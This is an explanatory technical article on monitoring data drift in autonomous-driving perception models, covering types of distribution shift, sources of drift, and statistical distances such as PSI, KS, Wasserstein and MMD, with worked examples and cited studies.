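# Monitoring data drift in autonomous-driving perception by comparing development data with field data

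## Development data, field data and the comparison between them

In automated driving, data drift is a difference between the recordings used to develop a car's perception model and the data the model receives once the car is on sale. A manufacturer can look for drift by collecting recordings from customers' vehicles and comparing them offline with the development recordings. The comparison measures how much the data has changed, but it cannot by itself establish whether the vehicle has become less safe.

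A perception model is the machine-learning component that turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings. The data comes from cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The description gives the position and type of nearby objects, the lanes, the traffic signs and the free space where the car can drive. Planning software uses this description to choose a path and a speed, so it does not account for a pedestrian the model has missed.

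Engineers train a perception model on examples instead of writing rules for recognising a pedestrian in an array of pixels. They collect many recordings, label each with the ground truth (the correct answer, supplied by people or labelling software), and run a training procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs match. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, count the lack of a written specification among the reasons why checks before release are often not enough.

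### Why a test score expires

Developers divide their labelled recordings into three sets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) describes this practice at the chipmaker Qualcomm and elsewhere. Developers use the training set, the largest of the three, only to fit the model. They use the validation set to tune settings and to catch overfitting, where a model has learned peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. They keep the test set for a final measurement. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch et al., 2023), by four engineers at the supplier Bosch, calls the three sets together "development data".

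The simplest way to divide the recordings is at random. Each set then holds about the same proportions of night, rain and motorway, and the test score is a fair estimate of how the model would do on more recordings of the same kind. The score doesn't measure how the model would handle anything missing from the recordings, such as a road sign introduced in 2026 if collection ended in 2024. Khademi, Hopka and Upadhyay of Ford (2023) make the same point in *Model Monitoring and Robustness of In-Use Machine Learning Models* about cross-validation, which averages the results of several different splits.

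A careless split between training and test data makes the test score too high even if conditions in the field never change. Video frames a fraction of a second apart are almost identical, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the test partly measures memory. The same problem arises when training and test scenes were recorded in the same places. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) examined NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for models that plan a path directly from sensor data, and found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They drew a new split with separate regions for training and testing, trained one version of each model on each split, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The three models that use sensor data scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100 after training on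 the new split, while a control model without sensor data scored 1.5 points lower. For DiffusionDrive, one of the three, the gap was 6.9 points at places where a drive from the original training set had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere.

An earlier result conflicts with this finding. Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and saw no drop in performance on a benchmark that partly uses artificially re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on the original recordings with two other models, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. Models seem to benefit from remembering places when the test replays real drives, as most such tests do. In online mapping, where a model draws the local road map from live sensor data, *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that some methods lost more than 45 points of mean average precision (mAP, a common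 accuracy score) on geographically separate data.

If a faulty split between training and test data inflates the test score, a manufacturer that uses that score as its baseline will measure worse results in the field from the first day, and may mistake the difference for drift.

### Three kinds of shift

Write x for an input, such as a camera image, and y for the correct output. Let P be the distribution of the development data and Q the distribution of the field data. The joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs factors in two ways:

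P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

Here P(y|x) is the probability that y is the correct output for the image x, and P(x|y) is the probability of the image x when y is in front of the car. Q factors in the same way. Each kind of shift is a change in one factor while the other stays fixed.

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs are distributed differently in the development data (P) and the field data (Q), so P(x) ≠ Q(x), but the distribution of labels for a given input stays the same, so P(y|x) = Q(y|x). For example, sleet on the lens can make images look unlike anything in the development data, but the correct label for a pedestrian in those images is still "pedestrian".

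Label shift occurs when class frequencies differ between development and field data, P(y) ≠ Q(y), but the appearance of each class stays the same, P(x|y) = Q(x|y). For example, if a city builds cycle lanes, cyclists might rise from 5% to 25% of all pedestrians and cyclists without looking any different. If a detector misses 2% of pedestrians and 10% of cyclists, its overall miss rate for the two classes rises from 2.4% to 4%, although it detects each class as well as before.

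In concept shift, the distribution of the correct output y for a given input x differs between the development data and the field data: P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x). This happens, for example, when a legislature changes what a sign requires of drivers. The sign looks the same and stands in the same places, but the correct output for its image has changed.

These are the usual definitions, and Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) give them in much the same form in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York. The Ford paper by Khademi and colleagues instead uses "concept shift" for any change in the joint distribution, P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y), which makes the sleet and the extra cyclists concept shifts as well. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) apply "label drift" to a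 change in the model's own predictions, which is not the same as a change in what is actually on the road.

Recordings from customers' cars mostly arrive without ground truth, so they show little beyond Q(x), the distribution of field images. Sleet changes Q(x) directly, and extra cyclists change it by altering the mixture of objects in the images. Unlabelled images do not show which of these two shifts has occurred. A change in a sign's meaning leaves Q(x) unchanged, so no comparison of images can detect it, however good the distance measure. The manufacturer has to learn of it from a change in the law or from new labels.

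Real changes usually combine several types of shift. Winter, for example, changes how the road looks and also reduces the number of cyclists on it. Some changes don't fit these types well. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, whose riders were absent from many datasets, so a detector would generally have classified them as pedestrians. The Hodge review treats the arrival of a new class as label shift, but a model with no output class for scooters cannot classify them correctly, however common they are.

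### Where drift comes from

The most obvious source of drift is change in the world, such as the seasons, new clothing fashions and rebuilt junctions. Abrecht and colleagues stress that these changes happen on different time scales, which affects how much field data a comparison needs and how often to repeat it.

Development data and field data can also differ because of where a car is sold, even if no time has passed. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where it meets different vehicles, weather and road layouts. The standard SAE J3016 defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions for which a driving automation system was specifically designed, including restrictions of environment, geography and time of day and the presence or absence of particular road features. The York review uses a traffic-sign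 detector to separate two cases. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the ODD, and no safety claim applies there. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but the training set may contain too few pictures of it for the model to have learned it. Drift towards Chinese signs means that somebody is using the car outside its ODD, while drift towards the rare sign reveals a gap in the development data.

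Sensors also change. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort camera, lidar and radar faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. A lidar's laser diode loses power with age, which shortens the sensor's range, and vibration and heat shift a sensor's alignment. They also observe that public datasets of difficult driving conditions consist mainly of bad weather, so the published evidence on drift is weighted towards weather too. Ageing may matter less than expected, at least for cameras. In *VALISENS* (2025), accelerated ageing by repeated heating and cooling produced no significant gradual loss of sharpness or calibration. Yet in the same project's testbed, object detection fell from 0.65 mAP to 0.54 and then to 0.28 as the camera's condition worsened. One initial round of ageing tests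 is thin evidence, but it counts against assuming that cameras degrade steadily with age. Cars also differ from one another when they leave the factory. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) lists piece-to-piece variation among camera disturbances, such as a lens sitting slightly off its sensor. A small development fleet will contain less of that variation than a hundred thousand customers' cars.

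Replacing a sensor can shift the data quickly. *ISP4ML* (2019) trained an image classifier on pictures processed to resemble the output of one camera sensor and tested it on pictures processed to resemble another's. Accuracy fell by 21.8% when the classifier received raw sensor data, but by only 4.3% when the data first passed through an image signal processor, which turns raw readings into an ordinary colour picture, with settings tuned for each sensor. The classifier sorted general photographs, so these figures do not transfer to driving, but a sensor change can reduce the accuracy of driving perception in the same way.

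The image processor can hide a change of sensor, but its software can also introduce drift. An update that alters exposure or noise reduction changes every later recording, even if the road stays the same. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a clear example outside perception. The processor load of a parking service had stayed between 0.22 and 0.52. After a software update, it swung between zero and nearly one, all three drift detectors exceeded their thresholds, and the combined alarm came about ten minutes after the update.

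Field recordings need the software version attached so that engineers can compare data recorded with the same version. Many comparisons use embeddings, lists of numbers with which a neural network summarises an image so that similar images lie close together. After an update to the perception model, embeddings from the old and new networks are not on a common scale, so engineers have to run both datasets through the same fixed network for the distances between them to be meaningful.

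### The offline comparison, step by step

Engineers first choose a reference set, which is the part of the development data, or a summary of it, that they will compare with the field data. Comparing field data with the training set indicates whether the model learned from similar data, while comparing it with the test set indicates whether the measured performance still applies. Developers often deliberately add extra examples of rare and dangerous cases to the training set, so comparing ordinary driving data with it will indicate drift even if driving conditions have not changed.

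Cars record far more data than they can send, so on-board rules called upload triggers usually decide which moments reach the manufacturer. A rule that saves hard braking will make it look more common in the field data than it is in actual driving.

Both datasets must first be reduced to features that can be compared. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the distribution of sensor data, at the level of pixels or lidar points, from the distribution of conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), at the level of weather, road types and traffic participants. Computing features at both levels helps identify the cause of drift. If brightness and contrast have changed but the mix of weather, roads and traffic has not, the likely cause is a camera or an update. If the mix has changed too, the cars are probably driving somewhere else or at another time of year. Counts of conditions can mislead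 when they come from the perception model. If the model mistakes scooter riders for pedestrians, an increase in scooter riders will appear as an increase in pedestrians.

A formula then reduces the difference between the two sets of features to a number. Several formulas can do this, including the population stability index, which compares the share of each dataset that falls into each bin.

It is hard to decide whether a measured distance between development and field data matters, because a large distance can be harmless and a small one harmful. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) points to shifts that leave the model's accuracy unchanged, for example when new data lies far from the boundary between two classes and on the correct side of it. Fields of yellow rapeseed might change the colour statistics of a region's recordings without hiding any cars. Conversely, Ferreira and colleagues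 warn that data resembling the training set is not always safe. The direct test is to label a sample of the field data and measure the model's errors on it. Labelling takes money and time, which is why, as Naveed and colleagues note, drift is so often used in place of a direct performance measure. Error-based detection also tends to come late, especially when the change is gradual, because prediction error may rise only after the underlying distribution has already changed, as *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) observes.

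Once the engineers have an answer, they can label more of the new data, retrain the model on it and release the new version, a loop that Abbaspour and colleagues call the data flywheel. They can also restrict the ODD, for instance by making a function unavailable in snow until a better model is ready. If the labelled sample shows no loss of performance, doing nothing is the right course, since retraining would add expense and the risk of new errors. If they do retrain, they have to update the reference set too, or the next comparison will flag data that the model has already been trained on.

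### On-board monitors, and counts of crashes and disengagements

An on-board monitor evaluates each input within milliseconds, while the car can still react. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026) describes one for driver-assistance cameras. A small network takes a single image and estimates the severity, from 0 to 1, of twelve defects such as fog, glare, motion blur and a blocked lens. The health score is the product of one factor per defect, each equal to (1 − severity) raised to that defect's weight, so one severe defect can make the whole score low. Lens blockage has a weight of 1.84, so a severity of 0.3 with no other defect gives a score of 0.7 to the power 1.84, about 0.52. A score below 0.6 counts as critical and can trigger a warning, a handover to the driver or a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Image compression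 has a weight of 0.76, so the same severity gives a score of about 0.76, which counts only as "degraded".

In Aher's tests, the score gave warning an average of 0.47 severity units before a standard object detector failed. These units measure synthetic damage, so the margin cannot be read as seconds on the road. The monitor also worked on real fog, rain and snow without retraining.

Such a monitor detects a muddy lens on one car the same morning, whereas a comparison of fleet data a month later would come too late to help that driver. It cannot detect an increase in cyclists, because each frame with a cyclist is normal and only the proportion of such frames over thousands of drives has changed. It misses slow changes for the same reason. Hodge and colleagues want monitoring during operation to cover gradual shifts as well as single odd inputs, and a car could keep running statistics of its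 own. But those statistics would describe only that car's drives, and only data pooled from many cars will show that a whole region or camera batch has shifted.

Counts of crashes and disengagements measure the behaviour of the whole vehicle. A disengagement occurs when an automated system hands control back to a human or a human takes it. Unlike drift numbers and health scores, these counts register harm and near-harm, and they include faults in planning and braking that perception data would never reveal. But crashes are rare, so the counts change slowly, and they give little information about causes. Reporting rules also leave gaps. California collected disengagement reports from companies testing automated vehicles, but its Department of Motor Vehicles did not require them for operations under a deployment permit, so the reports stopped where field data in the full sense begins. The state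 adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, which the department announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). According to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, companies must now also supply data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking.

The department's proposal for replacing disengagement reports also included the notices that police issue when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic rule. These notices could reveal a change in the meaning of a sign, the one shift that the other methods miss. A car that misreads such a sign still receives clear, familiar images, so its on-board monitor flags nothing, and the fleet's images still match the reference set. The first evidence from the road may well be a run of violations at the same kind of sign.

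## Statistical theory: measuring the difference between two datasets

The population stability index (PSI) is the easiest drift formula to work through by hand. It comes from banking, where lenders use it to check whether current borrowers still resemble those in the data used to build a credit-scoring model. Khademi and colleagues at Ford tried it on camera images with artificial noise.

### The population stability index

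The bins that PSI compares are ranges of values for a measured quantity such as brightness, and categories for a condition such as light. If p_i is the share of the development data in bin i and q_i the share of the field data, then

PSI = Σ (p_i − q_i) · ln(p_i / q_i)

with the sum running over all bins. A bin with equal shares contributes zero. Every other bin contributes a positive amount, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another.

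Suppose that 70% of the pedestrians in the development data appear by day, 10% at dusk and 20% at night, and that the shares in the field data are 50%, 10% and 40%.

| Light | Development share p | Field share q | ln(p/q) | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.336 | 0.067 |
| Dusk | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Night | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.693 | 0.139 |

The PSI is 0.206, and two thirds of it comes from the night bin. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends reporting a breakdown by category with every alarm because it shows engineers where to look.

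Multiplying out the brackets connects PSI to information theory:

PSI = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i) + Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), takes the logarithm of the ratio of each bin's share in P to its share in Q, then averages these logarithms using the shares in P as weights. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) usually differ, and in the example they are 0.097 and 0.109. PSI is their sum, 0.206, so swapping the development data and the field data leaves it unchanged.

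*Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* shows that if the mean of a normally distributed feature shifts and its spread stays the same, the two-way divergence equals the square of the shift measured in standard deviations. A PSI of 0.25 then corresponds to a shift of half a standard deviation.

An empty bin can make the PSI impossible to calculate. If the development data contains no snow and the field data does, the formula divides by zero. The same article simulated 1,800 comparisons with automatically chosen bins and could calculate a PSI in only four. It avoids the problem by adding a small constant, one divided by the total number of items, to both shares inside the logarithm. The result is then finite but depends on the size of the datasets. If snow goes from 0% to 5% of the recordings, the snow bin contributes about 0.43 with 100,000 recordings in total and about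 0.54 with a million. The Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't need a constant because it compares each dataset with the average of the two, which is never zero in a bin that contains data from either one.

### From a PSI value to missed pedestrians

Suppose the perception model misses 5% of pedestrians by day, 8% at dusk and 15% at night. It then misses 0.7 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.2 × 15 = 7.3% of them on the development data and 9.3% on the field data. The shift from day to night data raises the miss rate by two percentage points, although the model is no worse in any kind of light.

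If the shares change in the opposite direction, from 50/10/40 to 70/10/20, the PSI is again 0.21 and the miss rate falls from 9.3% to 7.3%. If the model instead misses 8% in all three conditions, the overall miss rate stays at 8% and the PSI is still 0.21.

If the miss rate within each bin stays the same, the overall miss rate cannot change by more than half the square root of the PSI. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits how much probability can move between bins at a given KL divergence. The bound is loose. For a PSI of 0.21 it is about 23 percentage points, while the miss rate in the example changed by only two. Even a PSI of 0.10, which is conventionally considered too small to act on, allows a change of nearly 16 points in the worst case.

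The PSI can also stay small when an important change occurs. Suppose the share of frames with lost cargo on the road rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. The lost-cargo bin adds only 0.0009 × ln 10, or about 0.002, to the PSI. If the model misses the cargo in half of these frames, the number of misses rises from 5 to 50 per 100,000 frames. The overall miss rate barely changes either, so the problem is partly due to averaging over all frames. A manufacturer that cares about lost cargo has to count it separately.

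### Sample size and thresholds

Under the usual rule for interpreting PSI, a lender need do nothing if the value is below 0.10, should investigate if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model if it is above 0.25. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces this rule to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis. The rule is now also used well outside banking. For example, *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* applies it to records of cancer patients.

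The bands take no account of how many samples went into the comparison. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that people used them without knowing how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes. A later theorem by Yurdakul and Naranjo, which Ba restates, supplies the missing link. With N independent samples from the development data, M from the field data, B bins and no drift at all, PSI behaves approximately like

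(1/N + 1/M) · χ²(B − 1)

where χ²(B − 1) is a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, a random quantity that averages B − 1. The table applies this to ten bins.

| Independent samples on each side | Average PSI with no drift | Value that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000018 | 0.000034 |

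With 100 samples from each of two identical populations, the average PSI falls in the "investigate" band, and chance alone pushes the PSI past 0.25 nearly one time in five. Potgieter and colleagues ran a million simulations of a comparable case, with 50 samples against an exactly known reference. The PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of them, slightly more often than the formula predicts. They also simulated a real shift with a true PSI of 0.1. The 0.25 rule detected it 55% of the time with 50 samples and 0.03% of the time with 500, because larger samples produce less noise to push the PSI over the threshold.

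With a million samples in each dataset, the chi-square threshold has the opposite defect. If the share of night pedestrians rises from 20.0% to 20.2% and the share of day pedestrians falls by the same amount, the PSI is about 0.000026. This is about twice the 5% threshold for three bins, so the change is statistically significant, but at the miss rates above it raises the overall miss rate by only 0.02 percentage points.

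The theorem does help with the lost cargo. With 50,000 independent frames in each dataset and two bins, "cargo" and "no cargo", the PSI would exceed 0.00015 only 5% of the time if cargo were equally common in both datasets. The PSI of 0.002 is more than ten times that threshold, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The chi-square approximation holds only if each bin contains enough samples. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, call for at least five expected samples per bin and at least 400 samples per dataset. In Ba's simulations with five categories, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate had a rate of 5.8% with 100 samples per dataset and 5.1% with 500. Treating the development data as exactly known, when it is itself a sample, is a more damaging mistake because it drops the 1/N from the formula. With equal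 sample sizes and five categories, this raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether any bin's share has moved by more than a tolerance δ chosen beforehand, rather than whether the two populations are exactly equal. They show that if no share moves by more than δ, a portfolio's default rate changes by at most δ times the sum of the default rates in all bins. The same argument applies to miss rates. If three bins have miss rates of 5%, 8% and 15%, which add up to 28%, a tolerance of two percentage points limits the change in the overall miss rate to 0.56 points, provided the rates within the bins stay the same. A manufacturer can therefore calculate δ from the largest increase in the miss rate it is willing to accept.

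Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and runs weekly for a year, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%, assuming independent runs. Testing many features has the same effect. A common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the results by strength of evidence and requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. This limits the expected proportion of false alarms among all alarms.

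Ba advises against drawing any conclusion from a test that raises no alarm unless the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting the smallest drift that matters.

### Successive video frames

All these formulas assume independent samples, but neighbouring video frames are strongly correlated. At 30 frames a second, 100 frames cover little more than three seconds of the same street.

Suppose each dataset contains 1,000 drives of 1,000 frames, and each drive takes place entirely by day, at dusk or at night. The million frames in each dataset then carry no more information about lighting than 1,000 independent observations. With N = M = 1,000,000, the formula gives a 5% threshold of 0.000012 for three bins. Chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.004, more than 300 times that threshold, so nearly every comparison would raise an alarm even without drift.

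Experiments on other kinds of data confirm the effect. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set the thresholds of several detectors on shuffled data, which removes the dependence between neighbouring samples, and then ran the detectors on real streams in their original order. On two streams, between 68% and 99% of runs raised a false alarm. Dependence explained only part of this, since those streams also contained real drift. Setting the thresholds on streams in their original order removed the false alarms, but the detectors missed almost all of the drift. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) reports a detector that raised alarms constantly once its data became correlated in time.

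Published performance figures may overstate how well drift detectors work on video. *CaDrift* (2026) tested three popular generators of artificial data streams and found no correlation between successive samples in any of them. Successive video frames are correlated, so a detector that does well on these streams may not do well on video.

The usual remedy for correlation between frames is to make the drive, or the vehicle, the unit of analysis. Engineers can take one frame per drive, or keep all the frames and estimate the effect of chance by shuffling whole drives between the two datasets. Either way, the effective sample size is the number of drives, so a million frames from 200 cars provide far less evidence than a million independent frames would. Upload triggers also violate the assumption of random sampling.

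### Distances for ordered and high-dimensional data

PSI does not depend on the order of the bins. If the 20% of pedestrians who left the day bin had gone to dusk instead of night, the change in light would have been smaller, but the PSI would have been 0.29 instead of 0.21 because dusk started with a smaller share than night.

Distances based on the cumulative distribution do use order. Let F(z) be the share of a dataset at or below the value z. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

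KS = max over z of |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|

In one dimension, the Wasserstein distance is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. It equals the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance moved. If day, dusk and night lie one step apart, the original change from day to night produces cumulative gaps of 0.2 at day and 0.2 at dusk, so the KS statistic is 0.2 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.4. For the change from day to dusk, the KS statistic is still 0.2 but the Wasserstein distance drops to 0.2, which matches the intuition that the light has changed half as much. The Wasserstein distance has the same units as the feature, so features measured in different units need rescaling before their distances can be compared.

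These distances handle one feature at a time. An embedding has hundreds of numbers, and two datasets can agree on each of them separately while differing in how they combine. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings. It needs a kernel, a function k(a, b) that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. One common choice is exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades. Then

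MMD² = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

If the datasets come from the same distribution, a development image resembles a field image as closely, on average, as it resembles another development image, and the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within the development data, 0.5 within the field data and 0.4 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.3. Engineers can set the threshold with a permutation test, in which they pool the embeddings, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, recompute MMD² each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the original value. The computation time grows with the square of the number of images.

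In the classifier test, engineers label every image "development" or "field", train a classifier on half of the images to tell them apart, and measure its accuracy on the other half. Without drift, the classifier can only guess. On 1,000 unseen images, half from each dataset, guessing gives an average accuracy of 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so 54% would be good evidence of a difference. The images that the classifier most confidently assigns to the field also show what has changed. But the classifier will use any clue, including a new compression setting. If frames from one drive are in both halves, it can learn to recognise the drive, and the result will look like drift even when there is none.

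### Images, embeddings and experimental comparisons

None of these methods works well on raw pixels. A two-megapixel colour image contains about six million numbers, and the distance between two such images depends heavily on trivial details, such as whether a parked car is ten pixels further left. MMD and similar tests also become less able to detect a real difference as the number of dimensions grows. So engineers first pass the images through a neural network and compare the embeddings or the network's final outputs.

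The classic study of this step, *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), predates large vision models. It used two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, and altered the test images in controlled ways by adding noise, rotating and shifting pictures, or removing images of one class. It then compared several ways of reducing the images to fewer dimensions, each followed by either a single MMD test or one KS test per dimension, with a stricter threshold for the KS tests to account for their number.

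| Input to the test | Shifts detected with 100 images | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, KS tests | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Outputs of the image classifier, KS tests | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier trained to separate the datasets | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best input was the class probabilities that the ordinary image classifier already produced. A manufacturer's perception model already produces such outputs too. The type of shift mattered more than the method. When the researchers removed images of one class, which is a label shift like the extra cyclists, KS tests on the classifier's outputs detected the shift 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. Reduction also discards information. Many different images share an embedding, so a shift that affects only the discarded information goes undetected. Rabanser and colleagues accept this limitation because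 such shifts should be rare when nobody is trying to fool the detector.

Some of the shifts that the tests detected did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. One example used a collection of objects photographed from all sides, with the views from 0° to 175° in one dataset and the rest in the other. The tests also detected a difference between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, a split that researchers had assumed to be random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

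More recent comparisons have not identified a single best test. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 features. With no drift, PSI with a cut-off of 0.2 raised an alarm on 29 of the 30 days at 100 records per day, on fewer than two at 200, and on none at 300 or more. For one feature with well-filled bins, the chi-square formula predicts an alarm on about one day in fifty at 100 records. The number of features and the sparsely filled bins probably explain much of the difference. When Singh shifted people's ages by up to 20 years, KS detected the shift on up to 90% of days and the classifier test on up to 46%. MMD with default settings almost never detected it.

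MMD's failure here seems to conflict with *Failing Loudly*, where one joint test did about as well as many separate ones. The likely reason is that Singh altered only one of the 14 features, age. A separate test on age measures that change alone, whereas a joint distance also includes the 13 unchanged features, which dilute it. Fog alters nearly every number in an embedding, so it is a fairer test of MMD.

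Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, study a case closer to driving. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to two others. One network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on the more difficult collection, so this drift was harmful. They then tested groups of 16, 32 and 64 embeddings with seven kinds of distance. Larger groups generally improved detection. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up squared gaps between cumulative curves, did well even with 16 images, while the Hellinger distance needed many more. The ranking of the distances changed with the network and the dataset. However, they calculated the detection rate only from groups that had truly shifted, so a test that raised an alarm for every group would also score well. Methods that judged one image at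 a time were only moderately good at separating familiar from unfamiliar photographs.

A manufacturer can choose a distance measure and a threshold by testing candidates on its own recordings, since it cannot take either choice directly from this literature. It can split the development data by drive to measure false alarms, and add known changes to the data to measure detection.

### Why input drift does not determine performance

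However good the distance, it describes the inputs. The average error of a model f in the field is

Error(Q) = Σ over x of Q(x) · Σ over y of Q(y|x) · loss(f(x), y)

where the loss is the penalty for answering f(x) when the correct output is y. Unlabelled field data reveals Q(x) and f(x) but not Q(y|x), so the same set of recordings is compatible with a low error and a high one.

Under the assumption of pure covariate shift, Q(y|x) equals P(y|x), which the labelled development data shows only for the inputs it contains. If 5% of field images come from snowy roads and the development data has none, the assumption gives no information about the model's errors on that 5%. The model's overall error could rise by up to five percentage points or could fall, depending on whether it does worse or better in snow than elsewhere.

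Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, says that estimating ordinary performance measures without labels is extremely hard and often impossible. Engineers can make such an estimate if they add an assumption about what has changed, but its accuracy then depends on how well that assumption holds.

### Estimating performance without labels

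The calculation that turned 7.3% into 9.3% estimated field performance without field labels, by combining miss rates from the development data with the share of each condition in the field data. The general method, importance weighting, gives each labelled development example x the weight Q(x)/P(x) and recomputes the error. In the example, a night pedestrian has a weight of 2 (0.40/0.20) and a day pedestrian has a weight of 0.71. The method requires that the correct output for a given input has not changed, and that every field condition occurs in the development data. The estimate becomes unreliable when a field condition is rare in the development data. If night makes up 40% of the field data but 0.1% of the development data, each night example has a weight of 400, and the result depends largely on a few recordings.

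One method estimates label shift using only the model's outputs. Suppose the model recognises 90% of cyclists as cyclists and mistakes 2% of pedestrians for cyclists. If c is the true share of cyclists among cyclists and pedestrians, the predicted share is 0.90c + 0.02(1 − c). A true share of 5% therefore gives a predicted share of 6.4%. If the predicted share in the field data is 24%, solving the equation gives c = 25%. With more classes, the equation becomes a system of equations based on the confusion matrix, the table of how often the model predicts each class for objects of each true class. The system has a unique solution if the matrix is invertible.

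The method assumes that cyclists and pedestrians look as they did before. Suppose sleet causes the model to mistake 10% of pedestrians for cyclists, while the true share of cyclists stays at 5%. The reported share rises to 14%, and the equation returns 13.6%, making the model's errors look like a change in traffic.

Other methods estimate accuracy in the field from the model's confidence. One version sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled development images above it equals the model's accuracy on those images. The share of field images above the same threshold is then the estimated field accuracy. This relies on confidence falling as errors rise, but neural networks are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar images. Object detection is harder because a pedestrian the model misses produces no output and therefore no confidence score.

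Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured what happens when the assumption is wrong. Their model predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel. In one scenario, the customers actually became less active. In another, a fault in the data pipeline set the recorded activity of a random half of them to zero. Both lower the recorded activity, but only the first makes people more likely to cancel. The researchers estimated the model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, using importance weighting and optimal transport. Optimal transport matches each new record with a labelled old one and assumes that the true answer has stayed the same.

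| What changed | Error if one assumes no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption held, but when the assumption failed, the estimate was worse than a baseline that supposed nothing had changed. When both changes occurred, neither method did better than this baseline.

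In driving, field images can be darker than development images because customers drive more at night, or because a software update has reduced the exposure. Importance weighting would treat an underexposed street at noon as a night scene and apply the night miss rate to it. The pixels may not be enough to distinguish the two causes, but the recording's time stamp and software version probably are.

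### Tests that look for harm, and tests that ignore expected changes

If some of the field data is labelled, engineers can test directly whether drift has harmed performance. They need about 1,100 independently chosen, labelled pedestrians to detect a rise in the miss rate from a well-established 7.3% to 9.3%, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the rise. This is far fewer than the recordings needed to train a model.

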